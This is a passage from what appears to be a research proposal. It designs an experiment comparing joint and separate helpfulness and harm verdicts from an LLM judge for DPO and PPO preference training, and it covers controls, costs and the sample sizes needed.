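To find out whether separate scoring itself helps, researchers would have to keep the prompts, responses, judge model, compute and training algorithm the same, and change only how the judge gives its verdict. Four versions would separate the main explanations:

| Version | Judge calls per pair | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1 | One overall verdict |
| Joint, repeated | 2 | Average of two overall verdicts |
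| Shared prompt | 1 | One verdict on each quality |
| Separate prompts | 2 | One verdict on each quality |

The repeated joint version controls for extra computation, since separate prompts use twice as many calls and averaging two verdicts can improve accuracy by itself. If the repeated joint version does as well as separate prompts, the benefit comes from the extra computation. The shared prompt tests whether the two verdicts need separate calls. If the halo effect is a serious problem, the shared prompt should do worse than separate prompts.

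All four versions should use the same definitions of helpfulness and harm, and the same trade-off between them. For example, the joint prompt could tell the judge to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one and otherwise choose the more helpful response, and the researchers could apply the same rule to the separate verdicts. The judge may still apply the rule more or less strictly than the researchers do, so they should check how often each version picks the safer response when the other response is more helpful. They could also train models at several trade-offs, since a model that is safer but less helpful than another isn't clearly better or worse.

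Each version would then supply one winner per pair for DPO, with the same starting model and settings each time. If any version yields no winner for a pair, the researchers should drop that pair from all four so that every model trains on the same pairs.

The first thing to measure is how often joint and separate scoring produce different winners. If they disagree on only 2% of pairs, the trained models will probably be hard to tell apart. In Lyu and Rahmani's audit, disagreement on about a fifth of pairs was enough to affect over-refusal. The prompts should therefore include plenty of borderline requests as well as ordinary ones.

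Labelling 20,000 pairs for all four versions would cost under $1,000. Each call costs less than a cent, and each pair needs about five calls because the repeated joint version can reuse the first joint verdict. Training would cost more, since each version needs several runs with different random seeds.

For the final evaluation, people or a different AI judge should compare the trained models directly. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference like the one between Alpaca3's 82.5% and 87.8% win rates over a starting model takes about 700 test prompts for each version. If one version beats the other 60% of the time in direct comparisons, about 200 prompts are enough. The evaluators should give an overall preference as well as separate scores, so that the test doesn't favour either format. The prompts should include harmless requests that look harmful.

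DPO would not show whether separate scores are more valuable with an algorithm that can use both. Researchers could test that with the PKU-SafeRLHF data, without collecting new labels. They would reduce its separate labels to one winner per pair, train a single reward model on the winners and use ordinary PPO, exactly as Ji and colleagues did with the single labels. If the resulting model matched the ones trained with two reward models, the separate labels would account for most of the gain over the single-label model. If it did no better than the single-label model, the gain probably came from the algorithm or from the extra safety marks.
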